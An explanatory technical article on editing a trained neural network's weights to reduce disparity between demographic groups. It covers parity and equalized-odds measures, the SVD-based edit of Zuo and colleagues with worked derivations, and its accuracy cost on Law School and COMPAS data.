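# Editing the weights of a trained neural network to reduce disparity between demographic groups, and the cost in accuracy

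## What a weight edit changes and how disparity is measured

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use networks and simpler statistical models to score people, and the scores can differ between demographic groups even when nobody intended it. A well-known case is COMPAS, a tool that United States courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022), its accuracy was similar for black and white defendants (67% and 69%), but black defendants were wrongly labelled high-risk about twice as often as white defendants, and white reoffenders were wrongly labelled low-risk almost twice as often as black reoffenders.

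A weight edit changes a trained model's weights without training the model again from scratch. It takes less computation than the more obvious repair, which is to retrain the model with better data or a different objective. Researchers have tried weight edits on language models, image generators, medical classifiers, deepfake detectors and small networks that take rows of a table as input.

### Layers, weight matrices and activations

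A neural network computes its output in layers. A lender's network might take two inputs, an applicant's income in tens of thousands of dollars and years at the current address, and output a credit score. The first layer multiplies the inputs by a weight matrix, a table of learned numbers, here with the rows (1, 0.5) and (−1, 1). For someone who earns $40,000 and has lived at one address for six years, the first row gives 1 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 and the second gives −1 × 4 + 1 × 6 = 2. The layer then applies a fixed non-linear function, here one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Both numbers are positive, so the result, called the layer's activation, is the vector (7, 2). The second layer multiplies the activation by its own weight matrix, which has the single row (0.1, 0.05), to give a score of 0.1 × 7 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.8. Real layers can have thousands of rows and usually add a constant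 to each row's result, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same.

A second applicant has the same income but has lived at the address for only two years. This applicant's activation is (5, 0) and the score is 0.5, so a lender that approves scores of 0.6 and above approves the first applicant and refuses the second.

Suppose people in one group move house more often. If a network uses years at an address as an input, its scores will differ between groups even though group itself is not an input, because years at an address carries some information about group. Deleting the group label from the data therefore does little to prevent the difference. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of web browsing, where a single visit to Pinterest only weakly predicts a visitor's gender, but a browsing history with many such signals predicts it fairly well.

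An edit can remove the address's influence inside the network by setting the second column of the first weight matrix to zero, so that its rows become (1, 0) and (−1, 0). This is equivalent to multiplying the matrix by a projection, a matrix that deletes chosen directions from a vector and keeps the rest. Both applicants now score 0.4, which eliminates the gap between them, but the first applicant no longer gets a loan. Multiplying the second layer's weights by 1.6 as well would raise both scores to 0.64, and both applicants would get loans. The gap is zero in either version, so measuring only the gap does not distinguish the two edits.

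### Three measures on one table

Measuring disparity takes more than two people, so the table below uses 40 invented applicants. It splits them into two groups by a sensitive attribute, the recorded characteristic (such as race or gender) that defines the groups. It also sorts them by score and by whether they would repay. A real lender never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid.

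| Score | Decision | Group A, would repay | Group A, would default | Group B, would repay | Group B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | approve | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | approve | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.4 | refuse | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | | 16 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

*Statistical parity*, also called demographic parity, requires the outputs to have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no decision, that means equal approval rates. Group A gets 13 approvals out of 20 (65%) and group B gets 9 out of 20 (45%), so the lender misses parity by 20 percentage points.

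*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced *equalized odds*, which requires the decision to be independent of group among people with the same true outcome. With two possible outcomes, this means that both groups must have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate. The true-positive rate, the share of repayers whom the lender approves, is 75% in each group (12 of 16 in group A and 6 of 8 in group B). The false-positive rate, the share of defaulters whom the lender approves, is 25% in each group (1 of 4 in group A and 3 of 12 in group B). Equalized odds therefore hold exactly.

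Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which compares true-positive rates but not false-positive rates. Under the original definitions, the two criteria differ even when group and outcome are both binary. For example, a lender could approve 75% of repayers in both groups and still approve twice the share of defaulters in one of them. Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, mistakenly call the criteria identical in the binary case.

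Many networks output a number and leave the decision to somebody else. For these, Zuo, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD*, measure the departure from statistical parity by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, or *KS distance*. It is the largest gap between two groups' cumulative output distributions:

KS = max over t of |F_A(t) − F_B(t)|

Here F_A(t) is the share of group A with an output of t or less. In the table, 2 of the 20 people in group A score 0.2 or less, compared with 8 of 20 in group B, a gap of 0.30. The gap is 0.20 at 0.4 (7 people compared with 11) and 0.25 at 0.6 (12 compared with 17). The KS distance is the largest of these gaps, 0.30, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. It exceeds the 0.20 gap in approvals because it covers every possible threshold. If the lender lowered its threshold to approve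 everyone above 0.2, the gap in approvals would grow to 0.30.

The lender gets 30 of its 40 decisions right, an accuracy of 75%. Some studies instead report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and on negative cases, which here is also 75%. The two measures can differ. For example, approving everybody would be right for 24 of the 40 applicants, an accuracy of 60%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing.

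### Parity against equalized odds

The lender satisfies equalized odds and fails parity, and it cannot have both while its decisions remain of any use. Suppose both groups share a true-positive rate T and a false-positive rate F. A group in which a share r would repay then has an approval rate of T × r + F × (1 − r), and the difference between the two groups' approval rates is

(T − F) × (r_A − r_B) = (0.75 − 0.25) × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.20.

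This is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate, or if T equals F, which would mean approving defaulters at the same rate as repayers. *Classification* proves the same conflict for scores in general. The proof depends on the outcome having two values; with three or more, both criteria can sometimes hold.

Whoever designs a weight edit has to choose between demographic parity and equalized odds, and both have critics. Hardt and colleagues object that parity lets a lender accept qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. This can happen without malice when the lender has little data on the second group. They add that when the groups' true rates differ, parity rules out even a perfect predictor, which equalized odds always allows.

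*Classification* reports the objection to equalized odds that, when groups' true rates of the outcome differ, the best available predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so forcing those rates to match makes it worse for some group than it had to be. The usual reply is that unequal errors still matter because they harm someone, often a group that was already badly off. A harder objection to answer is that equalized odds treats the recorded outcome as the measure of merit, when the record may reflect past injustice.

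### Why equal outputs can cost accuracy, and levelling down

Suppose 80% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people, but statistical parity requires equal approval rates, so the lender must either refuse some who would repay or approve some who would default. An imperfect model faces a less stark version of the same tradeoff. When group and target are correlated, the information that predicts the target also separates the groups, so an edit that removes the separation also makes the predictions less accurate. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) describes the two extremes, with no conflict between parity and accuracy when the target is independent of the group and the greatest conflict when the two coincide. Between these extremes, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, and Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a lower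 bound on it in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. These results measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, so if the records are wrong about one group, a model may lose measured accuracy without losing real accuracy.

The lender in the table can reach parity by approving four more people in group B, namely the three who scored 0.4 and one of the defaulters who scored 0.2. Alternatively, it can refuse four of the five people in group A who scored 0.6, for example the one defaulter and three of the four repayers.

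| | As now | Approve four more in B | Refuse four more in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, A and B | 65%, 45% | 65%, 65% | 45%, 45% |
| True-positive rate, A and B | 75%, 75% | 75%, 88% | 56%, 75% |
| False-positive rate, A and B | 25%, 25% | 25%, 50% | 0%, 25% |
| Accuracy over all 40 | 75% | 70% | 70% |

Both routes give exact parity, break equalized odds, and lower accuracy by five points. But refusing more people in group A does not help anyone in group B. Closing a gap by making results worse for the better-served group, without improving them for the other, is called levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) traces it to most fairness methods' goal of shrinking a gap while keeping as much overall accuracy as possible. That goal does not favour improving results for the worse-off group over worsening them for the better-off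 one.

Their case against levelling down is strongest where the model's performance is valuable in itself. A cancer screen can reach equal detection rates by missing more cancers in the group it used to serve well, which does nothing for patients in the other group. They limit the objection to losses that don't cause anyone else's gain. A lender with money for a fixed number of loans might refuse people in group A to lend to people in group B, but that would be redistribution, which needs a different argument. They propose constraining minimum rates instead of gaps, for example by requiring a screen to catch at least a set share of cancers in every group. Anyone reading test results therefore needs the rates for each group before and after the edit, because a smaller gap and an overall accuracy figure don't show who gained and who lost.

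### Four families of remedy

Weight editing is an alternative to three older kinds of remedy, which act before, during, or after training.

*Changing the data* means altering the training examples before training. A common technique, reweighing, weights each combination of group and outcome so that under-represented combinations count for more. It works with almost any type of model, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes, but it requires training the model on the altered data.

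*Changing the training* means building the fairness goal into the learning procedure. In adversarial debiasing, for instance, a second network learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the first network's output, and training penalises the first network when the prediction is correct. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, judge that such methods generally give the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They require access to the raw data and the whole training process, and often work only with certain types of model.

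*Output adjustment* corrects a model's scores or decision thresholds without changing its weights. Hardt and colleagues do this with a separate threshold for each group, randomised where necessary. Setting the thresholds requires statistics on how score, group and outcome are related, but applying them requires only each person's score and group. The technique suits models that users can reach only through an outside company's interface, which *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) describes as a common situation. In a comparison of 13 approaches from the three older families, Islam and colleagues found that output adjustment was generally the quickest and the least sensitive to errors in the training data, but its simplicity left little room to control the balance between fairness and accuracy.

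Computing a *weight edit* requires the network's weights and a set of examples, usually with group labels, called the edit data. The edit data need not be the original training data.

| Remedy | Original training data | Access to the weights | Group labels when making the change | Group labels at the time of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the data | yes | no, but the model needs new training | yes | usually not |
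| Change the training | yes | yes, training sets them anew | yes | usually not |
| Adjust the outputs | no | no | yes | usually |
| Edit the weights | usually not | yes | usually | no |

The choice of method often depends on the last column. A lender may hold group labels for a research sample but have no right or means to ask every new applicant for theirs. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 earlier methods that correct a model after training, 12 of which require the sensitive attribute at the time of use. Even where the label is available, critics can object that a system using it openly holds different groups to different thresholds. An edited network applies the same weights to everyone, though it is not blind to group, because someone chose those weights with the groups in mind.

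Another motive is the rising cost of training large models, which Zuo and colleagues point to. Many organisations start from a large general-purpose network that they could not have trained themselves. The training data may also be unavailable. Savani and colleagues give the example of a court that uses recidivism software from an outside supplier. Legal and licensing terms may keep the training data from the court, but it can use its own records of who reoffended as edit data.

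Di Gennaro and colleagues give another reason to edit a model rather than retrain it. Experts may spend a great deal of time testing a model before it is used in medicine or engineering, and they would have to repeat those tests on a newly trained model. After a small correction to the tested model, they might need to repeat only some of the tests, or none. This argument favors small edits in particular, and it holds only if the edit leaves most predictions unchanged.

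### Computed edits and fine-tuning

"Without training again from scratch" covers procedures that differ greatly in what they demand. At one end are edits that somebody computes by formula. A very simple one is Fair-FLIP, which Szandala and colleagues proposed in 2025 for deepfake detectors, networks that classify images or video as real or fabricated. As *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes it, the method measures how much each number entering the last layer varies between demographic groups, and then rescales the weight w that multiplies it:

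w′ = w × (1 + α − s)

Here s is a feature's variation between groups on a normalised scale, and the user chooses α. When α is 0.5, the edit multiplies a feature's weight by 1.5 if the feature does not vary between groups (s = 0) and halves it if s = 1. The calculation requires group labels for a small set of examples, but no group labels are needed afterwards.

Other formulas are more elaborate. Zuo and colleagues solve for a new weight matrix that stays close to the old one while keeping the gap between groups under a limit. *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2022) describes how to estimate what the weights would have been if training had left out the examples that widen the gap. This method needs the original training examples, so an owner who has lost them cannot use it.

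Fine-tuning, at the other end, continues training a model by gradient steps, each of which shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces some measure of error. One method tested by Savani and colleagues trains a second network to estimate the gap between groups from small batches of data, uses that estimate to adjust the first network by gradient steps, then repeats the process. Such procedures can take thousands of steps. They count as post-hoc only because they start from a trained model. Otherwise they are training, and someone must design a loss function, tune a step size and choose a stopping point. Savani and colleagues report no step count for their tests on tabular data, only a running time of roughly 30 minutes for each method.

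Another of its methods is a random search. It multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1, does this many times, and keeps the version that performs best on the edit data. It uses neither a gradient nor a formula for the answer.

These methods are hard to tell apart by name because researchers use the terms inconsistently. Zuo and colleagues call their formula "post-processing", the usual term for output adjustment. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a template for documenting bias-mitigation methods, reserves "intra-processing" for methods without additional training, but Savani and colleagues, who introduced the term, also apply it to fine-tuning.

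## Equalising group means and variances in one layer by singular value decomposition

Fair-FLIP rescales a network's weights feature by feature. Zuo and colleagues instead recompute a whole weight matrix at once, so that the layer's outputs have nearly the same average and spread in two groups but stay close to its original outputs.

Take one layer with weight matrix W. Its owner passes the edit data through the network and records the activation that enters this layer for each person. Let X be the table with one such activation per row, and let δ be the difference between the two groups' average activations, written as a column. Because the layer multiplies its input by W, the groups' average outputs differ by Wδ. The problem for the means is to find a new matrix W′ that solves

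minimise ‖XWᵀ − XW′ᵀ‖² subject to ‖W′δ‖² ≤ c_e

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and ᵀ turns rows into columns. The objective, on the left, is the total squared change in the layer's outputs over the edit data, and the user chooses the cap c_e. A second problem has the same objective but caps the difference in spread. Because the objective compares new outputs only with old ones, this part of the method needs group labels but not true outcomes.

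### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition, or SVD, writes any matrix A as a sum of simple pieces:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The v's are perpendicular input vectors of length 1, the u's are perpendicular output vectors of length 1, and the σ's are non-negative numbers called singular values. The matrix maps each v to the matching u multiplied by the matching σ.

The first weight matrix of the lender's network, with rows (1, 0.5) and (−1, 1), has singular values 1.5 and 1. It turns the input (2, −1) into (1.5, −3), which is 1.5 times as long, and (1, 2) into (2, 1), which has the same length. The two inputs are perpendicular, and so are the two outputs. The squared singular values sum to 2.25 + 1 = 3.25, which is also the sum of the matrix's four squared entries. The method depends on this equality, which holds for every matrix.

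Engineers often compress a network by dropping the small singular values of its weight matrices. To reduce disparity between groups, Zuo and colleagues multiply a weight matrix W by another matrix S before decomposing it, a technique borrowed from work on compressing language models. They choose S so that the singular values of WS measure the disparity. They need S because a large singular value of W may belong to a direction in which the groups are alike.

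### Capping the gap in means

For the means, they choose a matrix S_e that satisfies

S_e S_eᵀ = δδᵀ + εI

where I is the identity matrix and ε is a tiny number (0.00001 in their tests). Without ε, S_e would have no inverse in a layer with more than one input, and the method needs the inverse later. The singular values of WS_e then satisfy

σ₁² + σ₂² + … = ‖Wδ‖² + ε‖W‖²

The last term is negligible, so the squared singular values add up to the squared gap between the groups' average outputs. Keeping their sum below c_e keeps the gap below c_e.

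The edit leaves the directions u and v alone and replaces each σ by a smaller σ′:

W′ = (σ₁′u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂′u₂v₂ᵀ + …) S_e⁻¹

Because the u's are perpendicular, the change in the layer's outputs splits into separate terms, one for each singular value:

‖XWᵀ − XW′ᵀ‖² = k₁(σ₁′ − σ₁)² + k₂(σ₂′ − σ₂)² + …

The number k = vᵀS_e⁻¹XᵀX(S_e⁻¹)ᵀv measures how much a change in that singular value disturbs the outputs. To minimise the sum under the cap, add a penalty of γ times the sum of the σ′² and set the derivative for each σ′ to zero:

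2k(σ′ − σ) + 2γσ′ = 0, so σ′ = σk/(k + γ)

A singular value with a large k shrinks little, because changing it is penalised more heavily. If W already meets the cap, γ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, a numerical search finds the γ at which the squared σ′ add up to exactly c_e. On law school data, Zuo and colleagues set c_e to one fifteenth of the original sum, which leaves about a quarter of the gap in means (1/√15 ≈ 0.26).

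Substituting the decomposition of WS_e simplifies the formula for W′ to W′ = DW, where D multiplies the layer's output along each direction u by a factor k/(k + γ), which lies between 0 and 1. When ε is tiny, a single singular value accounts for nearly the whole gap, and its u points along Wδ. So the edit mostly shrinks the layer's output along the line that separates the two group averages. It does this for everyone, and it also shrinks any useful information that the layer passes on along that line.

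Suppose the lender's two groups have equal average incomes but differ by two years in average time at an address. Then Wδ = (1, 2). Shrinking the layer's output along that direction almost to zero changes the rows of W from (1, 0.5) and (−1, 1) to roughly (1.2, 0) and (−0.6, 0). Time at an address now has almost no effect on the score, but the income weights have changed as well.

A layer with one output has only one output direction, so the mean step multiplies every weight by the same factor. All scores move towards zero but keep their order, so the KS distance does not change unless the factor is zero. Zuo and colleagues write that their algorithm can be applied to any layer, but in a network that outputs one number, applying this step to the last layer would not improve the KS distance, which is their own measure. They edit the second-to-last layer, which has 256 outputs in their network.

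### Capping the gap in covariances

Two groups can have the same average score but different shares above a threshold, for example if one group's scores are more spread out. The method therefore also compares the groups' covariance matrices. The diagonal of a covariance matrix contains the variance of each number in an activation, and the other entries measure how strongly two of the numbers vary together. If M is the difference between the two groups' covariance matrices before a layer with weight matrix W, the difference after it is WMWᵀ.

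Repeating the earlier trick would require a matrix S_v with S_vS_vᵀ = M. No such matrix exists if group A varies more than group B in some directions and less in others, because M then has negative eigenvalues. (An eigenvalue of M is the difference in variance along one of M's own perpendicular axes.) Zuo and colleagues replace the eigenvalues by their absolute values, call the result |M|, and choose S_v so that S_vS_vᵀ = |M|. They then prove that

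‖WMWᵀ‖² ≤ σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …

where the σ's are now the singular values of WS_v. The fourth root of the right-hand side is known as the Schatten-4 norm of WS_v. The method caps the sum of fourth powers at a second chosen number, c_v.

The bound is exact when one group varies more than the other in every direction. In other cases it can badly overstate the gap. Let W = (1, 1), and suppose group A's variance is 1 higher than group B's in the first input and 1 lower in the second. The differences cancel, so the outputs have equal variances, but the bound is 4 and the edit would shrink the layer for no benefit.

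With fourth powers in the penalty, setting the derivative to zero gives a cubic equation for each singular value:

2γσ′³ + k(σ′ − σ) = 0

The equation has one real solution, which lies between 0 and σ, and the paper gives it in closed form. Another numerical search finds γ. For equal k, this penalty cuts large singular values by a bigger proportion than small ones, whereas the mean step cuts both by the same proportion.

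Exactly equal covariances may not be achievable. If group A's activations vary more than group B's in every direction, the only weight matrix that equalises the covariances is zero. Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, had the same problem with a method that projects data onto fewer dimensions, so they used an approximation that favours the directions in which the groups' covariances differ least. A positive c_v is the equivalent compromise in a weight edit.

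The formula also has a problem at the opposite extreme, when the groups' covariances agree exactly in some direction. S_v then has no inverse, so Zuo and colleagues substitute a pseudo-inverse, which returns zero in that direction. As a result, the formula deletes the inputs on which the groups' variances agree. If the covariances agreed completely, it would return a weight matrix of zeros. Covariances estimated from plenty of data will rarely agree exactly, but M also lacks full rank whenever the edit data contain too few people for the width of the layer. An implementation should probably leave those directions unchanged.

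### The order of the steps and the refit

The full procedure handles the covariances before the means:

1. Pass the edit data through the network and compute each group's mean and covariance matrix for the activations that enter the chosen layer.
2. Shrink the singular values of WS_v until their fourth powers add up to c_v, and convert the result into a new weight matrix.
3. Apply the mean step to that new matrix, using S_e and c_e.
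4. Put the result into the network and refit the last layer.

The refit exists to recover accuracy. If H holds the activations that enter the last layer after the edit, and Y holds the true outcomes, ordinary least squares gives the new last-layer weights as

(HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀY

The method as a whole therefore needs true outcomes, which an owner may lack. In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues replaced this formula with gradient steps on the last layer for 50 epochs (passes through the data), so their results measure the combined effect of a computed edit and a short round of fine-tuning.

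If the activations that reach the last layer have the same distribution in both groups, so does any score computed from them, and the refit cannot make the scores differ between groups. With positive caps, however, the distributions match only roughly, and a refit that optimises accuracy alone may make the scores depend on whatever group difference remains.

*LEACE* (2023) reports a similar effect in a classifier that predicts people's professions from a language model's activations for their biographies. An edit that equalised the average activations of men and women cut the typical gap in true-positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited activations then raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158, undoing more than half of the reduction. Statistical parity doesn't compare true-positive rates, so this result doesn't predict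 the outcome for Zuo and colleagues' method, but it is a good reason to measure disparity again after the refit.

### The least-change edit for the means

Zuo and colleagues allow only edits that rescale singular values because, they write, the unrestricted problem has no closed-form solution. However, the unrestricted problem of closing the gap in means does have a closed-form solution, which takes a few lines to derive.

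Let E = W − W′ be the matrix that the edit subtracts, and let C = XᵀX, which must be invertible. Each row e of E changes the outputs by a total squared amount of eCeᵀ, but affects the gap in means only through the product eδ. Fix that product at some number r. The cheapest row with eδ = r satisfies 2eC = λδᵀ for some number λ, so e is a multiple of δᵀC⁻¹. Choosing the multiple that gives eδ = r yields

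e = r δᵀC⁻¹/(δᵀC⁻¹δ), at a cost of r²/(δᵀC⁻¹δ)

Adding up the rows, the total cost is proportional to the squared length of Eδ, the part of the gap that the edit removes. The cheapest way to bring Wδ within the cap is therefore to shorten it without changing its direction, so that W′δ = tWδ with t = √c_e/‖Wδ‖. The result is

W′ = W − (1 − t) · Wδδᵀ C⁻¹/(δᵀC⁻¹δ)

If W already meets the cap, the least-change edit is no edit. Setting t = 0 removes the gap completely.

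The case t = 0 is essentially the formula in *LEACE*, applied to a layer. *LEACE* derives the smallest change to the activations themselves that gives every group the same mean. It proves that one transformation is best under a broad family of measures of that change, including the change in a layer's outputs. Its formula also adjusts a constant term, so it uses the covariance matrix of the activations instead of C.

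A small example shows the difference between the edits. Eight people have two-number activations:

- Group A: (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, 0) and (0, −2), with mean (1, 0)
- Group B: (0, 2), (0, 0), (−2, 0) and (−2, −2), with mean (−1, 0)

The difference in means is δ = (2, 0). Dividing XᵀX by the number of people does not alter W′ and makes the costs easier to read as averages per person. It gives a C with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Let the layer have one output and weights W = (1, 1). Then Wδ = 2, δᵀC⁻¹ = (4/3, −2/3) and δᵀC⁻¹δ = 8/3, so full removal gives

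W′ = (1, 1) − 2 × (4/3, −2/3)/(8/3) = (1, 1) − (1, −0.5) = (0, 1.5)

| Edit | Weights | Outputs, group A | Outputs, group B | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 4, 2, 0, −2 | 2, 0, −2, −4 | 0 |
| Singular values shrunk to zero | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 |
| Plain projection | (0, 1) | 2, 0, 0, −2 | 2, 0, 0, −2 | 2 |
| Least change | (0, 1.5) | 3, 0, 0, −3 | 3, 0, 0, −3 | 1.5 |

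All three edits remove the gap. Plain projection removes the first input, the only one whose average differs between groups. The least-change edit removes it too, but increases the weight on the second input, which tends to be high when the first is high. This replaces part of what the layer has lost without bringing back the gap. *LEACE* gives a similar two-input example, in which plain projection changes the data by 2 on average and the best edit by 1.

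The SVD edit looks worst here partly because the layer has a single output, which the edit can only rescale. In a layer with 256 outputs, it would mostly remove one direction and keep the rest. Even there, the least-change edit can never disturb the outputs more than the SVD edit for the same gap in means, because it minimises the disturbance over all weight matrices. Zuo and colleagues' tests do not include the least-change edit, so they don't show whether it would disturb the outputs noticeably less in a real network.

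### What equal means and covariances guarantee

Zuo and colleagues prove that if the activations entering the edited layer follow a multivariate normal distribution in each group, then giving the layer's outputs the same mean and covariance in both groups makes the network's final output independent of group. The layer turns normal inputs into normal outputs, and a mean and a covariance matrix determine a normal distribution, so the layer's outputs have the same distribution in both groups. Everything later layers compute from those outputs therefore has the same distribution in both groups too.

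The activations entering the edited layer in their own network cannot be normally distributed, because each layer except the last ends with a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. These activations are never negative, and many may be exactly zero. A sum of many such numbers can still be close to normal, so the argument may hold in practice, but the proof does not cover this case.

If a layer's outputs are not normally distributed, two groups can have equal means and variances but still have very different distributions. Suppose a layer outputs −1 or 1 with equal probability for group A. For group B, it outputs 0 with probability 3/4, and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, but the KS distance between them is 0.375, more than the 0.30 in the lender's table. If the network then replaces negative numbers with zero, the means become 0.5 for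 group A and 0.25 for group B, so the next layer receives inputs with unequal group means.

Weaker guarantees hold for any distribution. *LEACE* proves that group means are equal exactly when no linear predictor of group can do better than a constant guess. Equivalently, every linear score has the same average in each group. The paper calls this statistical parity, but it is weaker than equal distributions and doesn't guarantee that equal shares of each group score above a threshold. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the first result, showing that if the covariances are equal too, no quadratic predictor can beat a constant guess, though more flexible predictors may.

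Networks do use such leftover information. Quirke and Belrose equalised the means and covariances of the classes in a set of images and trained classifiers on the result. After about 16 epochs, two modern types of network suddenly improved, and they ended with a lower error than the same networks trained on the unedited images. This seems to have happened because the edit transformed each class differently, which left traces of the class in subtler statistics. A weight edit applies the same transformation to everyone's data, so it cannot leave such traces, but it also doesn't remove the subtler differences that were already there.

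Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, found that image classifiers rely mainly on means and covariances early in training and become sensitive to higher-order statistics later. This slightly weakens the case for equalising only means and variances, since people edit networks that have finished training. However, the finding concerns input images, and only one simple non-linear function and one linear layer follow the layer that Zuo and colleagues edit. After an edit to an earlier layer, more of the network could use the remaining differences between groups. Zuo and colleagues write that their approach could extend to higher moments, such as skewness, but do not work out how.

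Even the equality of means holds only for the edit data, and He, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that it does not automatically carry over to new people. Covariances are harder to estimate than means. A layer with 256 inputs has 32,896 distinct variances and covariances in each group, so a covariance matrix estimated from a small group can be mostly noise.

The conflict between parity and equalized odds also arises in activations. He et al. prove that when group and outcome are associated, an edit that equalises overall means must either leave a difference between groups among people with the same outcome or destroy the linear signal the model needs. When they tested *LEACE* on four image models, such differences persisted in all four. An owner who prefers equal opportunity can compute the means only from people with a positive outcome, as Kleindessner et al.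 do.

### Whether one step undoes the other

The mean step comes after the covariance step but cannot widen the remaining gap in covariances. It multiplies the weight matrix by D, which turns the covariance gap G into DGD. Since D shrinks outputs along perpendicular directions and stretches none, DGD cannot be larger than G. The covariance step has the same form whenever M is invertible, so if the order were reversed, it could not widen the gap in means either.

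The least-change edit lacks this protection because it shifts weight from some inputs to others. In the eight-person example, it raised the weight on the second input from 1 to 1.5. If the groups had differed only in their means and in the variance of that input, the edit would have multiplied the variance gap in the outputs by 1.5², or 2.25. Anyone using it should therefore reverse the order and apply the least-change edit before the covariance step, because once W′δ is zero, multiplying it by D leaves it at zero.

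### More than two groups

Zuo and colleagues define their method for two groups only. Extending the mean constraint is easy. With g groups, choose one as a reference and collect the differences between its mean and the others' as the g − 1 columns of a matrix B. If no column is a combination of the others, the least-change edit for full removal becomes

W′ = W − WB(BᵀC⁻¹B)⁻¹BᵀC⁻¹

This removes at most one input direction for each group after the first. In a test on a language model, *LEACE* equalised the means of 18 parts of speech by removing 17 dimensions, so adding a few more groups removes only a small share of a wide layer's dimensions.

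Kleindessner and colleagues can equalise means by race and by gender at the same time, which takes five directions with five racial categories and two genders. This does not equalise the means of the ten combinations of race and gender, so Black women, for example, could still differ from the overall average. Treating the ten combinations as separate groups would fix that and take nine directions, but some of the groups might be too small to give reliable averages.

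The covariance constraint is harder to extend to more than two groups because each pair has its own matrix M. Adding up the |M| matrices for all pairs and building S_v from the total still bounds every pair's gap, but the bound is looser, so the layer is shrunk more than the disparity requires. Merging groups avoids this problem but hides some disparities. Zuo and colleagues compare African American defendants with everyone else combined in their test on the COMPAS data, and equalising those two averages does not address differences within the combined group.

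## What equalising group outputs cost on law school and recidivism data

Zuo and colleagues tested their SVD edit on data about law students and criminal defendants. For each dataset, they trained a five-layer network, edited its fourth layer and refitted its fifth. They then measured the mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) and the KS distance between two racial groups. They averaged both measures over 50 random splits of the data, with 70% of records for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for testing.

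The Law School data contain 22,407 student records. The network predicts undergraduate grades from gender, admission test score, whether the student passed the bar exam, and another neural network's prediction of bar passage. The two groups compared are Black and White students. The task is artificial because students receive their undergraduate grades years before they sit the bar exam. If the other network used grades to predict bar passage, its prediction also contains information about the grades being predicted.

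The COMPAS data contain 11,001 records. The network uses features such as age, sex and type of assessment to predict whether a person will commit another crime within two years. The two groups are African American defendants and all other defendants.

Zuo and colleagues compared the edit with two output adjustments, from *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) and *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024).

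| Method | Law School, squared error | Law School, KS distance | COMPAS, squared error | COMPAS, KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited network | 0.055 | 0.376 | 0.185 | 0.256 |
| SVD edit | 0.088 | 0.235 | 0.214 | 0.130 |
| Chzhen and colleagues | 0.061 | 0.267 | 0.403 | 0.271 |
| Xian and colleagues | 0.062 | 0.258 | 0.227 | 0.156 |

The edit raised squared error by 60% on Law School and 16% on COMPAS. It cut the KS distance between the groups' outputs by 38% and 49% respectively, so considerable disparity remains. On Law School, the shares of each group predicted to score above a certain grade still differ by 23.5 percentage points.

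Zuo and colleagues say the edit's trade-off is similar to that of the other methods on Law School and better on COMPAS. Whether that is right depends on how the other methods work and what information they were given.

### Moving both groups to a common distribution

Both output adjustments aim to give the two groups the same distribution of scores. Suppose 80% of students belong to group A, with predicted grades that average 3.3, and 20% to group B, with an average of 2.9. Both sets of predictions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The method of Chzhen and colleagues corrects the score of a group B student with a predicted grade of 3.1 in three steps:

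1. Find the student's rank within group B. A score of 3.1 is one standard deviation above the group's average.
2. Find the score with the same rank in group A, which is 3.5.
3. Average the two scores, weighting each by its group's share of the population: 0.2 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 3.42.

A group A student with a predicted grade of 3.5 has the same rank and also ends up with 3.42. Because equal ranks always lead to equal scores, the two groups finish with the same distribution, here with an average of 3.22. This shared distribution is the Wasserstein barycentre of the two original distributions, meaning the common distribution that requires the least squared movement of scores. Unlike levelling down, this method raises the scores of the lower-scoring group, group B, by 0.32. Group A's scores fall by 0.08, which leaves the overall average unchanged.

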